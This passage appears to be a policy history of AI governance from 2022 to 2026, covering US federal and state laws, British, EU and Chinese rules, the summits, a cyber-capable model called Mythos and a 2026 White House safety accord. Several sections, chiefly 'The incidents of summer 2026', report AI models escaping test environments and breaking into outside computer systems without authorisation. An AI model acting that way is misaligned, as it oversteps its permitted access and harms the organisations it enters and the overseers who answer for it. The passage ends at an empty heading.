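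These officials also do not write federal law. In the two surveys combined, 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half did not feel informed enough to make them.

### Did the shock give technology companies more influence?

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, argue that ChatGPT acted as a focusing event that further concentrated power in the largest technology companies. They add a technology stream, which these companies dominate, to Kingdon's scheme. In their account, the companies also influence how governments define problems and choose solutions, mainly for their own benefit.

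The events of 2023 fit this argument quite well. OpenAI's chief executive proposed the licensing system, the White House's first safety commitments came from companies, and executives were prominent at Schumer's first forum. Officials had little choice but to consult the companies, because hardly anyone outside them had built such a model.

But it is hard to say how much of this influence was new. Schiff found that federal AI documents before 2021 already relied mostly on industry and government experts, despite many calls for public participation. The companies also wanted different things, and OpenAI was fairly small when it released ChatGPT. ChatGPT probably did increase the companies' access to officials, but access did not always get them the policy they wanted. In 2025, several large technology companies supported a federal ban on state AI regulation and did not get it.

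### The reversal of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this the previous July, so it was not a reaction to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which came out on the day of the revocation. Three days later he signed a new order requiring officials to review everything done under Biden's order and remove whatever they considered a barrier to American leadership in AI.

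Kelly left the AI Safety Institute in February. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said it would evaluate risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and oppose what he considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", but also for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this continued existing American policy.

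| Part of Biden's policy | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Reporting duty for very large training runs | Ended with the order |
| AI Safety Institute | Stayed in NIST under a new name, with a narrower view of risk |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Continued |
| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | The White House rewrote them in April 2025 but kept chief AI officers and extra checks on high-impact uses |

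The institute's change was therefore a succession in Peters and Hogwood's terms. CAISI kept staff who knew how to test models, which became important in 2026. The end of the reporting duty was a termination, and that duty was the only part of the order that placed requirements specifically on developers of frontier models.

The administration next tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on such regulation. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal money (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, *Regulating AI*, 2026). Many state officials objected, including Republicans. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, negotiated a shorter moratorium and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

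Trump returned to the subject on 11 December with Executive Order 14365. He created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to look for ways to withhold federal funds from states whose AI laws were "onerous". An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal state laws, so the administration still needed a court to strike them down or Congress to preempt them.

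### California's two bills

States had been moving quickly since ChatGPT's release. Hatz and colleagues report that state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, a 440% increase on 2022, though only 14 became law. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and that the 18 committees that had published reports gave more weight to benefits than to risks.

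In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. CSIS notes that the bill also put duties on companies that rent out computing power, and that the shutdown requirement was one of its most controversial parts.

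Critics also argued that fixed thresholds could become obsolete, so that the law would cover routine models but miss smaller ones with dangerous abilities (summarised in Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Newsom's view that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress from California had written to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties.

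Supporters of a law after a non-catastrophic shock will always face this demand for strong evidence, because nobody has been hurt yet. Casper and colleagues reply that insisting on the evidence first can make it harder to get, since companies hold much of it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues recommend starting with rules that make companies document and disclose risks.

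California's next law took this approach. After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report, which in June 2025 recommended more transparency. That September he signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. Its main requirements are that developers publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026). According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

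SB 53 has no shutdown requirement. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation in July 2025 and then removed it, so companies only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and was still in force that December.

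### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while Congress was debating the moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order against state laws. By then she had agreed with legislators to change it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

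The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, brought the act close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state replaced a threshold based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue test. The state also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours.

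New York went further in one respect by creating new bodies to carry out the law. The state's financial regulator can write detailed rules and enforce them. Its new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Hochul also said the state might require an AI "kill switch", an idea that had largely disappeared from state bills after SB 1047.

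In November the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers had to register by 1 January 2027, when the act would take effect. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) describes a state centre where researchers will study whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them. In December 2026 New York had several new AI bodies, but the act was not yet in force.

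### Did the window close, or did the work move?

The argument that the window closed is that the federal government can still require little of AI companies. Congress passed no general law, and the one duty that Biden placed on frontier developers lasted less than fifteen months. CAISI still needed companies' agreement to test their models. State legislators succeeded only after they gave up the strongest parts of SB 1047. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed and that those that became law were more modest and matched what companies already did.

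Others can argue that much of the policy survived. CSIS compared nine American and foreign frameworks and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety plan, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Many American bills also define the models they cover by the amount of computing used in training, an approach CSIS traces to Biden's revoked order.

Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the law requires independent audits, a requirement that California and New York had dropped. OpenAI supports using the three states' common approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are based. The think tank AEI usually favours light regulation,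 but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point.

Both readings are partly right. The federal window for binding rules closed, but Downs's cycle does not explain why, because people were still searching for and reading about AI in 2025. The window closed because Kingdon's politics stream changed when voters elected a president who had promised to revoke the order. Testing continued under another name, and the attempt to regulate developers moved to states whose governments the election had not changed.

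Whether ChatGPT led to the state laws is less certain. SB 53 and the RAISE Act came about three years after its release, and legislators had seen many stronger models by then. ChatGPT helped make AI a normal subject for legislation, but the failure of SB 1047 probably had more influence on the content of the later laws.

The states' role is also insecure. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal programmes into law.

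The privacy group EPIC was still fighting federal attempts to override state AI laws in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's argument that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws. But Congress can, and a bill like Obernolte and Trahan's could suspend the RAISE Act before New York had much chance to enforce it.

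## AI safety institutes, summits and laws outside the United States

ChatGPT reached most of the world on the same day, so other governments' responses help separate the effect of the shock from that of American politics. Britain set up a body to test models. The European Union added rules to a law it was already negotiating, and China extended an existing system for controlling algorithms.

### How British policy changed in 2023

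In July 2022 the British government published a plan to leave AI to existing regulators, so that the financial regulator, for example, would deal with AI in banking. Its central principle was that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" (quoted in Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Regulators were supposed to ignore hypothetical risks and prefer guidance to new rules. The Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, warned that the regulators lacked expertise, money and coordination.

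Rishi Sunak became prime minister a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, and his government kept to the plan in its March 2023 white paper. Ministers accepted that the plan might not suit foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, but thought specific regulation would be "premature".

That spring the government also announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which copied the approach of the earlier COVID-19 vaccine taskforce. The new taskforce was mainly meant to give Britain its own capabilities in foundation models and to spread their use. It therefore began as an acceleration institution, one whose main task is to advance a technology. By the end of the year it had become a safety institution, one whose main task is to test or limit a technology's harms.

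The change began with two open letters. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They had met Sunak that month and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In June Sunak announced the summit, refocused the taskforce on safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the March letter, to lead it.

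*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung 2025) finds that Britain shifted its approach in response to a sense of crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The timing supports this account. GPT-4 was already out when ministers called regulation premature, and no clearly better model appeared before June. The change was in what prominent people said about the risks. Some of them ran AI companies, which also fits the argument by Khanal and colleagues that ChatGPT gave technology companies more influence.

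But framing AI as a crisis did not lead to a law. A week before the summit, Sunak complained that only the companies were testing their models and said they should not be "marking their own homework". He also said Britain would not "rush to regulate".

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The idea of a global AI summit was older than ChatGPT. A House of Lords committee had proposed holding one in London five years earlier, though to discuss ethics rather than catastrophe. The government used the 2023 summit to turn the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

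Labour won the July 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but it did not then introduce a bill to impose it. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing American investment. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime.

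### Staff and access, but no legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, priority access to publicly funded supercomputers and £66 million a year, several times what Congress first gave the American institute. Companies let the institute test leading models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that this one worked as quickly as a start-up. Anthropic can still stop cooperating with the institute at any time.

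The institute's tests give ministers information they could not easily get elsewhere. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Narayan also listed recent cases of AI agents doing things their operators had not intended, including one that the institute reported.

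Britain's AI Security Institute cannot legally compel anyone to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). This became a practical problem in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". Officials reportedly wanted to secure American systems first (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*). Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

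Britain regained access to the models after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a sign that the Trump administration was becoming more open to international safety work. Britain had no legal means to force the reversal.

In October ministers said they would consider using a cyber security bill to improve reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Better reporting would tell the government more about failures but would not give the institute a right to test models.

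The institute does have the prime minister's attention. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, that AI's capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and credited Sunak with founding the institute, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute, which was created in response to a shock, was now helping to put the subject back on the agenda without a new one.

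### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few, such as social scoring by governments, and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants. It also required chatbots to tell people that they were talking to a machine. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

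National governments began to fill that gap before ChatGPT's release. In the Council of the EU, where they negotiate laws, diplomats settled the text of the Council's version of the act in November 2022, and the Council adopted it on 6 December, six days after the release. The text included a section on general-purpose AI, under which some of the high-risk requirements would have applied to systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, once the Commission had worked out how to apply them.

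After ChatGPT, legislators began to regulate the models themselves. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for providers of general-purpose AI to its version of the AI Act. Negotiators then created a stricter category for models that could pose "systemic risk", which at first meant those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. France, Germany and Italy tried that autumn to replace the binding rules with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers, but negotiators reached a deal in December. The act came into force in August 2024.

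The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control.

In July 2026, after companies complained about the cost of compliance, the EU amended the act to postpone its main high-risk requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the same law gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a larger role. The EU did not delay the rules on general-purpose models, which legislators had added last. Those rules had applied since August 2025, and the office could enforce them from 2 August 2026, so they took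 effect before the high-risk rules at the centre of the 2021 proposal.

The office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit has only 36 staff. The EU has the legal right to inspect models that Britain lacks, and far fewer people to do the inspecting. (For the Commission's access to Anthropic's Mythos model, see *Claude Mythos and American AI oversight in 2026*.)

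Enforcement in the member states is further behind. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight governments had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact. It also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into another AI company's systems that July.

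### New rules, old narratives

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied how the European Parliament's documents described AI between 2020 and 2024. The narratives stayed remarkably stable, and ChatGPT had little effect on them, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German institute where Goldmann works. Throughout, Parliament treated AI as promising and governable, and called for coordinated regulation.

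This is compatible with the new rules on general-purpose models, because a narrative can stay the same while legislators apply it to something new. Members who already believed that Europe should regulate AI only had to agree that chatbots and the models behind them were AI too. Britain's plan, by contrast, rested on the principle of not regulating the technology itself, so ministers would have had to abandon that principle to introduce rules on models. The study also covers only Parliament, whose negotiators settled the final category of systemic risk with the Commission and national governments.

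Politicians may not have led the public debate. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards, and its preliminary findings suggest that academics were steering the discussion. But this method probably understates the politicians' role, because academics write many opinion articles, while politicians can also use speeches and bills.

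### China's rules on generative AI

China already had two relevant sets of rules. From March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, the regulator and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", which covered computer-generated text, images and sound. Providers had to check users' identities and label content that might mislead people.

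OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies soon announced rivals. China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. Under the draft, providers would have had to guarantee that their training data was accurate, which is close to impossible for a model trained on much of the internet. The final rules require providers to take effective steps to improve the quality of the data. The rules also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public.

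Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms, as the earlier rules required. In practice, officials have turned this into a licence by requiring companies to get their approval before opening a chatbot to the public. The first approvals came at the end of August 2023, and by the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. Under a technical standard from February 2024, testers put at least 1,000 questions to a model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer.

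Many of these tests concern political content, including anything that might undermine the state. China's rules therefore limit what its government considers harmful, which only partly overlaps with the dangers the British institute studies.

Ritchie and colleagues write that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading player of the board game Go in 2016, encouraged Chinese investment in AI and the national AI strategy of 2017. The Chinese government imposed controls later, once companies were offering chatbots to the public.

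### From Bletchley to New Delhi

*Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2025) counts the Bletchley summit among the first international initiatives on generative AI, along with the G7's Hiroshima process and reports from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Governments agreed at Bletchley to hold more summits, but the later ones paid less attention to safety.

| Summit | Main statement | Who signed it |
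|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier models could cause serious harm, and countries should cooperate on the risks | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU, without China |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain |
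| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI and its benefits, with voluntary cooperation | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain |

The most specific promises came from companies at the Seoul summit, where sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, agreed to write safety frameworks that would keep the risks of their models at a tolerable level. The commitments were voluntary, but California later required large developers to publish such plans. The Bletchley summit also led to a regular scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which continued after the summits moved on to other subjects.

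At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. Britain declined to sign the summit's statement for nearly the opposite reason, saying it did not deal adequately with national security. At the New Delhi summit, companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

Downs's cycle could explain this change, since the alarm of spring 2023 had faded. But the host countries and attendees had also changed. Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so a larger summit will spend more time on who gets to use AI. The statements also became easier to sign as they required less of signatories.

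Burnham is trying to revive the original subject through the G20, a group of large economies. Britain takes over the group's presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and the use of AI for public benefit. The AI Security Institute is to propose international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the original series, in Geneva in 2027.

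### The network of institutes

The OECD describes the British institute as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Governments agreed at the Seoul summit to connect these institutes, and an International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The United States chaired the network, whose members were nine countries and the EU. China was not a member.

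The network lets testers compare methods, which matters because small changes in how they question a model can alter the result. Members have run joint tests, including some in several languages. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British and American institutes had already removed the word from their own names that year.

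The new name describes the work fairly well, and probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. But membership doesn't give a country the right to test another country's models. Britain and the United States both belonged to it when the White House asked companies to keep their models from British testers.

### Why one shock had different results

The three governments responded to ChatGPT largely with what they already had.

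| | In place by November 2022 | Added after ChatGPT | Time from ChatGPT's release | Power to block or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A plan for existing regulators, but no bill | Testing institute | 11 months | No |
| EU | A draft law with a section on general-purpose AI | Duties on model providers | 20 months to become law, 44 to enforcement | Yes |
| China | Algorithm filing and rules on generated media | Approval of public chatbots | 8½ months | Yes |

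ChatGPT probably made the most difference in Britain, where the resulting institution has less legal power than those in the EU or China. The EU would almost certainly have passed an AI Act without ChatGPT, though probably with weaker rules on general-purpose models. China would probably have regulated chatbots too, since its deep synthesis rules already covered generated text. Britain's July 2022 plan, however, included no body to test frontier models, and the government would have had little apparent reason to create one in 2023 without the shock.

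Three cases cannot show that earlier preparation was the cause. China's regulator can issue rules without winning a contested vote, and Britain had good access to the industry because Google DeepMind is based there. Sunak also had a majority in Parliament and could have proposed a law, so the lack of a draft does not fully explain why he didn't.

A draft law may also fail to pass. Canada's government introduced an AI bill in June 2022 and proposed amendments on general-purpose systems after ChatGPT's release. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, while it was still in committee. By then Canada had opened a safety institute, which did not need the bill. A government can set up a testing body with existing money and staff, even when its legislature is unwilling or slow to act. This helps explain why Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten countries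 besides Britain, while few governments have passed binding rules on frontier models.

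## Claude Mythos and American AI oversight in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. The Trump administration had by then revoked President Biden's AI order and spent more than a year mocking worries about AI safety. But about two months after the announcement, President Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government examine such models before release. Mythos was a second test, after ChatGPT, of whether a demonstration can change American policy, this time when most of the officials involved had not wanted to be persuaded.

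### What Mythos could do and who could use it

Anthropic reported that Mythos could find security flaws in software and develop exploits, the code or methods for taking advantage of them. This helps whoever gets the model first. A software company can use it to find and fix its own mistakes, but an intruder could use the same results to break in.

Anthropic therefore gave a small number of companies early access to Mythos. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that about 50 companies had it by early May, and that the White House opposed a plan to raise the number to 120. Officials mainly cited security, but they also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the added companies and government users, which Anthropic denied. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

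All this happened during a fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon. About two months earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not change its contract to allow "all lawful use" of its models. Some officials were now phasing out Anthropic's models while others were trying to get more agencies access to Mythos.

Mythos demonstrated a capability and exposed a vulnerability, but almost nobody could try it. Most people never used GPT-3 either, and it seems to have changed nothing in Washington. Unlike GPT-3, which wrote text, Mythos threatened computers that the government and banks rely on, and the NSA could check Anthropic's claims for itself. A shock may lead to new institutions even if the public doesn't experience it firsthand, as long as the right officials can see the danger directly.

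### The May agreements and the cancelled signing

In early May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. It already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. When the commerce secretary renamed the institute in 2025, he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

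The White House was also considering an executive order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the options included a formal government review of new models, and that some officials wanted the government to see models first without being able to block their release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug", according to the law and policy website Just Security. That would have been a much stronger system, because the Food and Drug Administration can block a drug from being sold.

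Trump called off the signing in late May, hours before the ceremony. Just Security attributes this to concern that the order could slow American companies competing with China. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) says the industry had complained of overregulation. The two explanations are compatible, since companies often cite competition with China when they argue against regulation.

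The order seemed to be dead, but Trump signed a version of it on 2 June, this time without a livestream or public ceremony (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) calls the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The main concession to industry was that the government would ask for up to 30 days with a model instead of 90.

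OpenAI had a complete plan for federal regulation ready and published it that same week, while its chief executive was meeting congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It acted as one of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, although it was also one of the companies the plan would regulate.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order gave officials 60 days to set up a review process, which would work as follows:

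1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can attack or defend computers.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
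4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

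Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The White House added a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. The order does bind federal agencies, which had 30 days to begin improving their defences. It also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and the government could share the work of finding flaws and distributing repairs. Like CERT, the clearinghouse cannot make a software company fix a flaw.

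The tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to escape its developer's control, would not qualify on those grounds. The order also sets no deadline for the NSA's director to decide whether a particular model is covered. It does not provide for foreign regulators such as the European Commission, so their access to a model like Mythos would depend on its developer and on their own laws.

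The choice of the NSA is surprising, because CAISI already had testing agreements with the leading developers. The order does not name CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. As with Reagan's 1984 directive, the NSA got a central role without a vote in Congress.

### A confidential framework

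Officials drew up the voluntary framework that summer but did not publish it. On 9 September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking for its release (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress, on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, on the right. They accepted that the government might have to keep some details secret. But they argued that the public should know the standards and structure of a process that could restrict access to important technology, and that Congress needed the same information to write a law.

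They also argued that the government would harm competition if it showed the framework only to the largest companies. Those companies could plan for its tests and influence its design, while smaller developers would have to guess.

The administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models. If CAISI stopped, outsiders lost one of the few ways to judge the quality of government testing. Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training models to do well on them, but it doesn't require hiding the rules for deciding which models to test or what happens afterwards.

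### What Mythos changed

Much of the policy was already under way before April. CAISI was testing models, in line with the administration's 2025 action plan, and the White House cyber office was working on a framework that would require the Pentagon to test any model before federal, state or local governments used it. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* quotes two sources who said this framework was fairly far along, and one of them said work on it had begun before Mythos.

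The Pentagon framework only slightly weakens the case that Mythos caused the June order. The framework concerned models that governments use, whereas the order covers a developer's most capable models regardless of who uses them. The order also does not contain the Pentagon testing requirement. Axios itself points to a closer precedent, the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had ended 15 months earlier.

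Mythos therefore seems to have made the administration willing to accept an old idea. This effect is easier to see than ChatGPT's because the same president was in office before and after the shock. Unlike the 2025 reversal in American policy, the change in spring 2026 did not result from an election.

Other things happened at the same time. David Sacks, who had dismissed a "doomer industrial complex", had recently left his job as the White House's AI adviser for a seat on an advisory council. Voters were angry about data centres. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos's abilities, which showed officials that keeping one model private would not solve the problem. Platformer, whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic, still attributes the change to Mythos. Axios and Defense One, which have no such connection, give much the same account.

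The resulting powers were small, since the government gained no right to see a model or stop its release. Six months is also too short to say what will last. The order was still in force in December 2026, but the next president could revoke it in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The next round of policy responded instead to disclosures over the summer by several AI companies that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports four such cases at Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models had gone beyond their test environments.

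Concern also came from inside the companies. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. *The New York Times* reported at the end of September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

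By then the public was also worried. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes growing pressure on the White House, with midterm elections five weeks away.

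Nobody died in the summer's incidents, so they were not a catastrophe. But they were failures, so what followed was closer to reform after an accident than to the response to Mythos. Mythos worked as Anthropic intended, and people were alarmed by what someone might do with it. In the summer, models did things their developers had not intended, to organisations that had not agreed to take part. There were faults to investigate, and people could ask who had ignored a warning.

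The incidents also needed a different remedy. The June order was meant to let the government and selected companies prepare before a powerful model reached everyone else. Neither such preparation nor prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers would do much about a model that breaks in during a test, apparently without anyone wanting it to.

The two episodes are still connected, because the April demonstration probably made the later failures look more serious than they would have a year earlier. A model that gets out of its test environment is much more worrying if it is also good at breaking into other computers, and officials had seen from Mythos how good a model could be at this.

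### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, not only for systems more capable than people.) Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, did not sign. The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to establish four layers of control:

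- **Internal controls** to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from entering other systems.
- **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** to make its own assessment of the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board of directors** to receive reports from all of them and make sure the company acts.

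Banks and other large companies have long used similar layers, because people who run a system are not the best judges of whether it works. The accord adds that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

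### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

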